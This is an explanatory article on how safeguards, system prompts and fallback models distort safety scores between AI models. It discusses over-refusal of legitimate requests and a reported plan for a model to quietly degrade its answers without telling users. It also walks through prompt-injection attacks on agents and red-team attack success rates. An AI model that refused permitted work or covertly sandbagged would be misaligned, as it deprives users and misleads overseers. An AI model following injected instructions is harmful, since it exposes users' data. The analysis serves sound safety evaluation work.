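# How safeguards, system prompts and reasoning settings change safety comparisons between AI models

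## What a safety score measures and how a comparison goes wrong

A safety score is a number that summarises how an AI model behaved on a set of test requests. It might be the share of dangerous requests the model declined to help with, or the share of attacks that got past its defences. Developers of large language models usually publish these scores with each new model, in a document called a system card. Readers use the scores to judge whether one model is safer than another.

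The score also depends on the test conditions, such as whether the model has instructions from its developer or filters around it. Changing these conditions can affect the score more than changing the model would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test using long conversations about child safety, in which a simulated user tries step by step to steer the model towards something harmful. The model behaved appropriately in 86% of the conversations when Anthropic sent them to it directly, and in 99% when Anthropic first gave it the instructions used in its consumer app.

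### The layers between a trained model and its user

Developers save copies of a model's numerical weights during training, known as snapshots, and the snapshot they test isn't always the one they release. For example, Anthropic tested how well Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards resist attack on an earlier snapshot, and expressed confidence that the results hold for the final one. Developers also test versions they never release, such as a *helpful-only model*, which has little or no training to refuse harmful requests. They use it to measure capability, meaning what the model could do for a criminal if the refusals failed.

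The *core model* is the trained model alone. A tester reaches it through the API (application programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to the model), with no system prompt or safeguards. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer or the product places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's published system prompt for its app, claude.ai, includes explicit rules on child safety. A *reasoning setting* controls whether the model thinks before it answers and, where users can adjust it, how much (the effort level). Many products also give the model tools, such as web search or the ability to run code.

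Other protections sit outside the model's weights and are called *external safeguards*. A *classifier* is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them or send them elsewhere. A *probe* is a lighter detector that often reads the model's internal activations, the numbers passing through the network as it works, and flags suspicious content. When a detector flags a request, the product may refuse it or use a *fallback*, which sends the request to another, usually less capable, model. Controls on user accounts are also external safeguards.

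A *surface* is the route by which someone uses a model, such as the bare API, a consumer app, a coding agent or a browser agent. The *deployed system* is the model together with everything a user encounters on that surface. The *configuration* is the full set of conditions in a test, including the model snapshot, system prompt, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and surface.

A company can sell the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use one model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to anyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the two products scored differently on a test of dangerous biology questions, the whole difference would come from what surrounds the model, such as its safeguards.

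Configuration effects also appear outside any one company's products. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran six models through safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and structure its work, for instance by splitting a task into pieces and merging the answers. Its preregistered main test was of the hypothesis that safety rates are the same in every arrangement. The results strongly contradicted the hypothesis (a chi-squared statistic of 262.3 on 3 degrees of freedom). The effect of scaffolding varied widely between benchmarks, and the pooled rates are only a rough index because each benchmark defines a safe answer differently. The study also had a configuration error. Scaffolded runs were supposed to have an output limit of 2,048 tokens (fragments of words), twice the limit for direct runs, but every run was mistakenly limited to 1,024.

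### What the usual measures count

The *harmless response rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model responds to without helping to cause harm. Refusals count, and so do answers that steer the person towards something safer. Anthropic measures the rate with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Deciding what counts as help often takes judgement. In one scenario from Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the model declined to name an injection dose but gave detailed advice on injecting more safely. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many such responses, even when the model had discouraged drug use. A grader with a background in harm reduction might well have passed some of them.

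The *over-refusal rate* is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines. The harmless response rate means little without it, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect harmless response rate and be useless. Among the models in Anthropic's July figures for claude.ai, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best harmless response rate, 99.20%, but also the worst over-refusal rate, 1.54%. The rates for Opus 5 were 98.54% and 0.47%. If people ask 100 legitimate questions on sensitive subjects for every harmful one, then out of 100 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, Sonnet 5 would give about 0.7 fewer harmful answers than Opus 5 and refuse 107 more legitimate questions. With a different mix of users, the comparison could favor Sonnet 5, and neither rate shows what the mix is.

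Agents show the same trade-off, sometimes starkly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model on coding and computer tasks without its production safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security work (useful to both defenders and attackers) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Its rank could therefore be first or last, depending on which result a reader saw.

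Even the two rates together don't measure how useful a harmful answer would be to the person asking. A model can give few dangerous answers because it refuses well or because it knows little. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on chemistry questions closely related to weapons knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but o1 had answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 45%. Someone who got past the refusals could have learned much more from o1. The models are long out of date, but the reasoning still holds. It led Bowen and colleagues to ask companies to report test results from before and after they add safety measures.

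The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that succeed, and it means nothing until one knows how many attempts the attacker had. Some testers count each attempt. Others count a scenario as a success if any one of many attempts worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how far apart the two counts can be. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability

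1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The number 392 comes from a study that compared two ways of attacking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, with 8 tries at each of 49 settings. The other added an optimised string to the prompt and had one try. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and concluded that changing the settings was the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to a drug trial that compares survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on the old one.

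They then reran part of that experiment. With one try per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% whatever the settings, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). With the best of 49 tries, it rose steadily with temperature. The same settings can therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on how many tries are counted. When they sent 160 plain prompts, with no attack, 50 times each at high temperature, they succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% in an earlier study with a different judge.

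### Confounding, and how to split a gap

A comparison suffers from *confounding* when the two sides differ in something other than what is being studied, and that difference also affects the result. If one hospital gives a new drug and a better-staffed hospital gives the old one, the difference in recoveries reflects both the drug and the staffing, and adding more patients at each hospital won't separate the two effects. Safety comparisons have this problem when both the models and their configurations differ.

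Write a score as Y(model, configuration). Model A runs under configuration a, and model B under configuration b. The gap that a reader sees is Y(A, a) − Y(B, b). To split it, add and subtract the score that model B would get under A's configuration:

Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) = [Y(A, a) − Y(B, a)] + [Y(B, a) − Y(B, b)]

The first bracket is the model difference, which compares the two models under one configuration. The second is the configuration effect, which compares model B under both configurations. Demographers and labour economists have long split gaps between two populations in much the same way.

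The middle term could just as well be A's score under B's configuration:

Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) = [Y(A, b) − Y(B, b)] + [Y(A, a) − Y(A, b)]

Both equations are exact and give the same total. They give the same model difference only if changing the configuration moves both models' scores by the same amount. If a system prompt helps A more than it helps B, the model difference is larger under configuration a than under configuration b. Statisticians call this an interaction, and when there is one, the difference between two models has a separate value for each configuration.

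A comparison at *matched settings* tests both models under the same configuration, as far as possible, which removes the configuration effect. A comparison at *default settings* tests each model as its developer ships it and deliberately keeps that effect. Either can be sensible, but it is a mistake to attribute a difference between configurations to the models themselves.

Even when the configurations match, a comparison can go wrong if the two tests use different questions, definitions of harm or graders. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the AI grader's instructions alone changed one model's harmful response rate from 13.3% to 37.5%.

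### The child safety figures

Anthropic's July figures are a good example because they cover both surfaces for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The company's policy experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for each simulated user, and an older Claude model played the user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
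|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |

Suppose someone compares Opus 5 in the app with Opus 4.8 on the API. The gap is 99 − 89, or 10 points in favour of the newer model. Hold the surface at claude.ai and the split is

10 = (99 − 96) + (96 − 89) = 3 + 7

Hold it at the API and the split is

10 = (86 − 89) + (99 − 86) = −3 + 13

So the same 10-point lead contains a model difference of +3 on claude.ai or −3 on the API. Moving from the API to claude.ai improves Opus 5's score by 13 points and Opus 4.8's by only 7, an interaction of 6 points. If Opus 5 were tested on the API and Opus 4.8 on claude.ai, the newer model would trail by 10 points.

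If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The difference between the two models is then −3 ± 5 points on the API, which is well within noise, and +3 ± 2.8 on claude.ai, which is barely larger than its margin and is calculated from scores that Anthropic rounds to whole points. The reversal may not be real, and Anthropic itself describes the two models' child safety performance as comparable. The configuration effects are much clearer, at 13 ± 4.5 points for Opus 5 and 7 ± 3.6 for Opus 4.8. The mixed gap of 10 points has a margin of about 3.6, so it would easily pass an ordinary significance test, even though most or all of it came from the change of surface.

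Later, in September, Anthropic ran its single-message test of harmful requests on Claude Fable 5.1 and compared the results with Opus 5's. The models ranked in opposite orders on the API and claude.ai, which noise can't explain. On the API, Fable 5.1 had the lower harmless response rate, 94.67% (± 0.73) against 96.34% (± 0.16). On claude.ai it had the higher one, 99.53% (± 0.08) against 98.54% (± 0.14). Comparing Fable 5.1 on claude.ai with Opus 5 on the API gives a gap of 3.19 points, which combines the effect of changing surface with a model difference of +0.99 (measured on claude.ai) or −1.67 (measured on the API). All the scores on claude.ai are close to 100%, which would shrink the differences between models but couldn't reverse their order, so the two models must respond differently to the change of surface.

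The September child safety figures show a looser version of the same pattern. Four models have scores on both the API and claude.ai, and their order reverses between the two. Fable 5.1 is last on the API with 84% and first on claude.ai with 100%. The API scores are too close together, given their margins of error, to put much weight on their ranking. But a reversal is plausible, because Anthropic adjusts the claude.ai system prompt to address weaknesses it finds in the core model, so a model with more weaknesses can improve more. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, did about as well on child safety as Opus 5.

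The API scores for Opus 5 pool runs with thinking on and off, while claude.ai offers the model only with thinking on, so the 13-point difference reflects a change of reasoning setting as well as a system prompt. Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on, on both surfaces, so its API score and Opus 5's come from slightly different conditions even though they appear in the same column. Anthropic also left its real-time probes out of both columns, so the claude.ai scores don't cover the full deployed system.

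The split also needs a third score, which often nobody has. The July table has no score for Claude Mythos 5 on claude.ai because Anthropic doesn't offer that model there. In comparisons between companies, the third score is usually missing. An outside tester can run one company's model with another company's published system prompt, but not with the other company's private classifiers. If each developer publishes one score under its own configuration, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

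## Classifiers, probes and fallback models

Companies can publish results for their own models with safeguards on and off, and Anthropic has done so for several. In these results, safeguards sometimes remove a large difference between models and sometimes make a score worse.

### What happens to a request

A classifier can check a request before it reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes this step for Claude Fable 5, the guarded public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models, and kept flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5.

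If the request passes, the agent uses a tool to fetch the emails, and a probe can inspect them before the model acts on them. The probe guards against *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Other probes read the model's activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway, so the check takes little extra computation. A developer can run it on everything and send only suspicious cases to a slower classifier. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the filtering system that Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 catches harmful prompts more reliably than the old one and costs much less to run.

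The model then writes an answer or chooses an action, which another classifier can check. Some of Anthropic's agent products offer *auto mode*, which combines probes on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both.

When every check passes, the user gets the model's own answer. When a check fails, the system can end the conversation with a hard block or use a fallback model. Which one happens can depend on where the model is used. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered the prompts that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. The API refused flagged prompts unless the developer had enabled a retry on Opus 4.8.

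### How a test scores a blocked request

The program that runs a test, called a harness, has to turn each of these outcomes into a score. The usual choices are:

| Outcome | Test of harmful requests | Test of legitimate requests | Test of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model answers | Safe or harmful, depending on the answer | Answered, unless the model itself refuses | Right or wrong |
| Hard block | Safe, or dropped as an error | Refused, or dropped as an error | Wrong, or dropped as an error |
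| Fallback model answers | Safe or harmful, but under the main model's name | Answered, unless the fallback model refuses | Right or wrong, but under the main model's name |

These choices can move a score a long way. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model that, on its own, gives a harmful answer to 4% of them. Its harmless response rate without safeguards is 96%. Now add a classifier that flags 800 of the requests. The model answers the other 200 and gives 8 harmful answers. If the harness counts blocks as safe, the rate is 99.2%. If it drops blocks as errors, 8 harmful answers out of 200 give 96% again, and the classifier seems to have done nothing. If a fallback model answers the 800 flagged requests and gives harmful answers to 8% of them, the total is 72 harmful answers and the rate is 92.8%, worse than with no safeguards at all. (The example assumes that flagged requests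 are no harder to handle than the others. In practice they probably are.)

Testers also have to notice when a fallback happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced it. In long tasks the switch could happen midway, in which case both models contributed to the result.

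Understanding AI reports that Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to subtly degrade its answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Critics objected that researchers couldn't benchmark such a model properly. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would openly send those users to Opus 4.8 instead.

### Prompt injection with and without safeguards

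Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes three prompt injection tests in which attackers get many tries. For the coding test, the security company Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier models on 40 scenarios, then ran it against the newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical desktop, also used Shade, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios.

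The browser test used 129 web environments, with 10 attempts in each, and attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). A program inside the environment checked whether the hidden instruction had worked. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All figures are for runs with thinking on, because reasoning settings also affect the results.

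| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.18% (4/40) | 0.54% (1/14) | 0.25% (1/14) | 3.70% (11/129) | 0% (0/129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7/40) | 0.09% (5/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 1.46% (4/14) | 0.93% (9/129) | 0% (0/129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.41% (11/40) | 0.82% (4/14) | 0.46% (3/14) | 29.7% (71/129) | 0% (0/129) |
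| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23/40) | 2.09% (15/40) | 7.14% (7/14) | 5.11% (8/14) | 31.5% (81/129) | 0.08% (1/129) |

In the browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 34 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5 when both models ran without safeguards. With auto mode, one of 1,290 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against the other three models, so the test could no longer rank them. If the attempts are independent, zero successes in 1,290 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. They probably aren't independent, because each environment was used for ten attempts.

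Probes alone had a weaker effect. In the coding test they cut the success rate by roughly 70% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, but by only 9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 without probes and less robust with them. The difference without probes is about nine successes in 8,000 attempts, too few to rank the models, but the unequal benefit is another example of a configuration's effect depending on the model. In computer use, probes cut the success rate by 28% to 54%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded hardly changed, and for Opus 4.8 it rose from 7 to 8.

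Auto mode itself may not account for the whole difference between the browser and the other tests. Anthropic published no browser results with probes alone, so readers can't tell how much the classifier on actions added. The attacks may also have been easier to stop. Anthropic first generated the attacks in its browser test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones, according to its September system card for Fable 5.1. Attackers who had worked directly against auto mode might have succeeded. Anthropic warns that models can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

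Anthropic says Claude Cowork always uses prompt-injection probes, even when auto mode is off, so the "without safeguards" column for the browser doesn't match any version of Cowork that people can use. The column is still a useful measure of the core model. It is also closer to what a company gets when it builds its own browser agent on the API, because the model comes without these protections there, as the technology news site VentureBeat points out. With auto mode off, Cowork has probes but no classifier on actions, and the table has no figure for that setup.

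Press coverage can blur the difference between a model and its safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. The article said the result applied to Anthropic's own software, but its headline credited the model. No attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 with auto mode either, but almost 30% did without safeguards.

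### Two figures for Opus 4.8 "with safeguards"

Anthropic had published browser results for Opus 4.8 two months earlier, in that model's system card. VentureBeat reported them as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The July card for Opus 5 gives the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but 0.08% with auto mode. The numbers of environments and tries were also the same, so the safeguards probably explain the difference.

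VentureBeat says the May figure covers Claude in Chrome (a browser extension) and Cowork with the full set of safeguards. Anthropic defines the July setting more precisely, as probes plus the classifier on tool calls. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards between the two tests, or the two labels may cover different protections.

Chance could also explain the gap. The 0.5% rate in May is about six successes in 1,290 attempts, against one in July. If both setups were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in eight. With thinking off, the order was reversed, with no successes in May and one in July. The sixfold drop from 0.5% to 0.08% is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

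### When the fallback model is worse

Anthropic also ran its automated behavioural audit on Opus 5 with fallback enabled. In this audit, one AI model tries to elicit bad behaviour from the tested model in simulated scenarios, and another model scores the transcripts. The main audit included about 3,200 investigations per model. The version with safety classifiers included about 1,000, and a flagged request could be blocked outright or answered by Opus 4.8.

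Several of Opus 5's scores got worse with its safeguards on. Opus 5 alone had done as well as Opus 4.8 or better on almost every measure, so each fallback passed the conversation to a model that was less aligned on average. Opus 5 was more willing to help with prohibited hacking with its safeguards than without them, though still less willing than earlier models.

Anthropic argues that the whole system is nevertheless safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is worth less to an attacker. At such low scores, the company says, the audit mostly measures how willing a model is to help, and says little about how much damage the help could do. The argument is easier to test if expected harm is written as a product:

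expected harm = (chance that the model helps) × (how much the help is worth)

If Opus 4.8 helps with harmful requests twice as often as Opus 5, falling back to it still reduces harm as long as its help is less than half as useful to an attacker. Anthropic has evidence that Opus 5 is better at hacking. But the audit didn't measure how useful Opus 4.8's help was after a fallback, so it doesn't show whether falling back increased or reduced harm.

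The argument also depends on what Opus 5 would have done with the flagged request. A weaker model's answer may well be an improvement if Opus 5 would have helped, but even a weak fallback model can only add harm if Opus 5 would have refused. In its September card, Anthropic acknowledges that fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The case for fallback is therefore strongest against an attacker who has got around the main model's refusals. A hard block would be safer than fallback in both cases, but it would leave legitimate users without an answer.

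Anthropic ran a second fallback audit in September, with about 720 investigations per model. It compared Fable 5.1, with every classifier and fallback on, with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but no cyber classifiers. Mythos 5.1's other classifiers could block a conversation but not pass it to another model. Fable 5.1 was again slightly worse on several measures, but this time Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on prohibited hacking, which Anthropic attributes to its lack of cyber classifiers. The September audit therefore compared two sets of safeguards, while the July audit compared a model with safeguards to one without them.

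### Fallback in the injection tests

Capability matters much less in prompt injection. An agent that forwards a user's private messages to an attacker does the same damage however capable its model is, because the damage depends on the agent's access to data and tools. Switching to a fallback model doesn't change that access, so the user is worse off if the fallback is easier to hijack.

In September, Anthropic ran its prompt injection (PI) tests with cyber and biology classifiers on for the first time, so flagged requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers had been off in July. Because they were now on in both columns of the results, Anthropic renamed the "without safeguards" column "without PI probes". In the original coding test, Opus 5's failure rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios it failed rose from 13 to 27 out of 40. Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of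 the requests.

The effect was larger for Fable 5.1. The table shows which model answered requests sent to it when the prompt-injection probes were off, and where the attacks succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share handled by a fallback model | Successes against the fallback model | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 95% | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 requests |
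| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | about 64% | every success | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Gray Swan's benchmark of competition attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 runs | 4 of 5,471 runs |

A score with fallback is a weighted average. If a fallback model handles a share f of the requests, then

overall rate = (1 − f) × main model's rate + f × fallback model's rate

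For the original coding test, the calculation is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 9.77%, or about 9.3%, close to the 9.26% Anthropic reported. The published rate for Fable 5.1 therefore almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

The zeros for Fable 5.1 need caution because the classifier chose which requests the model answered. Perhaps the requests that looked least like hacking also contained the weakest attacks. A fair test would send the same attacks to the model with fallback off, and Anthropic's figures come close to that for the previous generation. In July, attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded 0.45% of the time in the coding test, with failures in 8 of 40 scenarios. In September, attacks on Fable 5, which has the same weights, succeeded 9.70% of the time, with failures in 31 scenarios, but Opus 4.8 had answered 99% of Fable 5's requests. A change in the test probably doesn't explain the rise,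 because Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, scored about the same in both months with thinking on.

The browser results are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 without safeguards had a rate of 29.7% in July, and Fable 5 with fallback did better in September, at 6.04%. But Anthropic used 129 environments in July and 110 in September, and the rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also fell. In the September test, about 12% of the attempts that triggered a fallback succeeded, compared with about 1% of the rest.

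Fallback caused no apparent harm on Gray Swan's benchmark, which reuses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Fable 5.1's attack success rate was about 0.06% when a fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5 fell back in 60% of runs and also did about equally well either way. One likely reason is that the Shade attacker had trained against earlier Claude models, so falling back to Opus 4.8 gave it a familiar kind of target.

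Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Without probes, its attacks succeeded 19.47% of the time against Sonnet 5, 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. With probes, the rates were 15.76%, 12.80% and 18.21%. Probes cut Opus 5's rate by four-fifths but Sonnet 5's by only one-fifth, so Fable 5.1 replaced Sonnet 5 as the model with the lowest rate. Still, given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios for every model.

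Anthropic's argument for fallback is reasonable when a user wants dangerous help, but it doesn't cover an agent under attack by a third party. With auto mode on, only one attack in the browser test succeeded in September. It was against Fable 5 and came after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### One model under two names

In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported agentic safety results for Mythos 5 and applied them "by extension" to Fable 5. This is sound for the core model, since the weights are the same, but not for the deployed system, as the later coding results show.

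Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. In the fallback audit, the model ran with every classifier except the cyber ones. Anyone comparing Fable with Mythos to isolate the effect of safeguards therefore has to check which safeguards Mythos had in each test.

Independent benchmarkers had a bigger problem, because they couldn't get access to Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how they handled Fable 5. Some scored whatever answer a user would receive, and others tried to score only Fable 5's own answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and it included Opus 4.8's answers in the score. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, only 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic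 questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still got the highest score then recorded, 53%.

Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published results both with a fallback model and with refusals counted as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as wrong, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On the overall Vals Index, the same change lowered the score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the classifiers mainly flagged questions on particular subjects.

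The two GPQA scores also give a rough idea of how accurate Fable 5 was on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8's answers added 37.62 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62% of the questions. It answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly, so it can't have refused more than 44.44%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was therefore between 89% and 100%. The low score was due to the classifiers and is almost no evidence of how much science the model knew. Someone with a biology question was still likely to get Opus 4.8's answer or none, which is a good reason for Vals AI to publish the low score as well.

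The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part:

| | Tasks Fable 5 completed alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | not reported |

Fable 5 was one point behind GPT-5.5 on the tasks it completed alone and two points behind overall. On the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same on both sets, which suggests that the diverted tasks weren't much harder and that the switch caused most of the drop.

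The evaluators said Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but if the overall rate of 22.0% is a simple average, only about 15% of tasks had the lower pass rate. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Account and data rules can therefore prevent a comparison from being made.

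### The safeguards change after the test

Developers can change external safeguards without retraining the model or renaming the product. The day after Fable 5's launch, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the classifiers sent the question to Opus 4.8. Within days the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and brought it back in July with a new classifier. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on the model. Users complained that the model had become less intelligent. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group took a day to find the explanation: the weights were the same, and a classifier was passing the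 hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. The launch score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond was therefore measured with a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. A new run would probably score much higher, with no change in the model's knowledge.

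Fable 5.1 changed the safeguards again in September. Its cyber classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Requests flagged for biology now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, a weaker model. That change would raise a blended score even if the classifiers flagged the same number of questions.

Anthropic also compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in its launch benchmarks. paddo notes that the two scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote, but according to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In Anthropic's own injection tests, every successful attack in the coding tests was against the fallback model, but 8 of the 29 successes in the browser were against Fable 5.1 itself. paddo wrongly writes that all the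 successful attacks were against the fallback model.

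## System prompts

A system prompt acts on the model directly, unlike classifiers and probes, which work around it. The model reads the prompt before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it the day before a launch without changing the weights, and a tester who omits it or writes a different one is testing a different configuration.

### What a default prompt contains

The default prompt in a consumer app can be thousands of words long. It typically gives the model a name and today's date, describes its tools, sets the tone and format of its answers, and adds rules for sensitive subjects. Companies can change those rules shortly before release. While testing Opus 5 without a prompt, Anthropic found that the model sometimes gave too much detail in conversations about self-harm and speculated about which mental illness the user might have. Before the release, it added instructions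 to the claude.ai prompt telling the model not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, not to suggest substitutes that cause physical discomfort, to keep answers short where appropriate, and to send people to licensed professionals for a diagnosis. Anthropic reports that the unwanted behaviour then became noticeably less common. These rules don't apply to products that other companies build on the API unless those companies write them into their own prompts.

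Outside testers have to decide whether to use a system prompt and what to put in it. Testing without one comes closest to showing the behavior that training produces. A neutral prompt gives the model a role, such as research assistant, but no safety rules, which is closer to how companies use models. A safety prompt contains instructions to refuse harmful requests or to be careful, so the score also depends on how well the model follows instructions.

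In practice it is hard to keep these tests apart. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design questions to 19 models and aimed to use one neutral prompt for all of them. It used a prompt because the models varied more on harmless questions in pilot runs without one. The prompt describes a computational biology assistant and asks it to answer "as completely as possible". It has no safety language, but asking for complete answers itself encourages models to answer.

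Five models also received 36 of the questions under four other framings. One had no prompt, one described a senior researcher who uses judgement about dual-use risks, one vouched for the user's credentials, and one instructed the model to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. Rates for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt.

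Anthropic's API returned the great majority of these refusals as filtered content, so they came from a safeguard that a system prompt couldn't affect. They therefore don't show that Anthropic trains its models to behave consistently whatever the prompt. Even a bare API call doesn't always test the core model, since the API may have its own filters.

Testing software may add instructions to a model's input even when researchers leave the prompt empty. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes runs of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with and without a safety prompt. In the runs without one, the software still added a directive that turns off thinking in Qwen models. The researchers disclosed this and labelled the condition "no safety prompt", which is more accurate than "no prompt".

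### Refusing more or judging better

Suppose a safety prompt raises a model's refusals of unsafe requests from 80% to 90%. The model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as picking a suspect from a line-up, separates the two. It needs the refusal rate on unsafe requests, H (for hits), and the refusal rate on safe ones, FA (for false alarms):

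d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Signal detection theory treats the model as if it scored each request for danger and refused every request above some threshold. The scores for safe requests form one bell curve, and those for unsafe requests form another, higher on the scale. The distance between the two peaks is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), or discriminability. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, the criterion. A positive c means the threshold is above the midpoint, so the model tends to answer, while a negative c means it tends to refuse.

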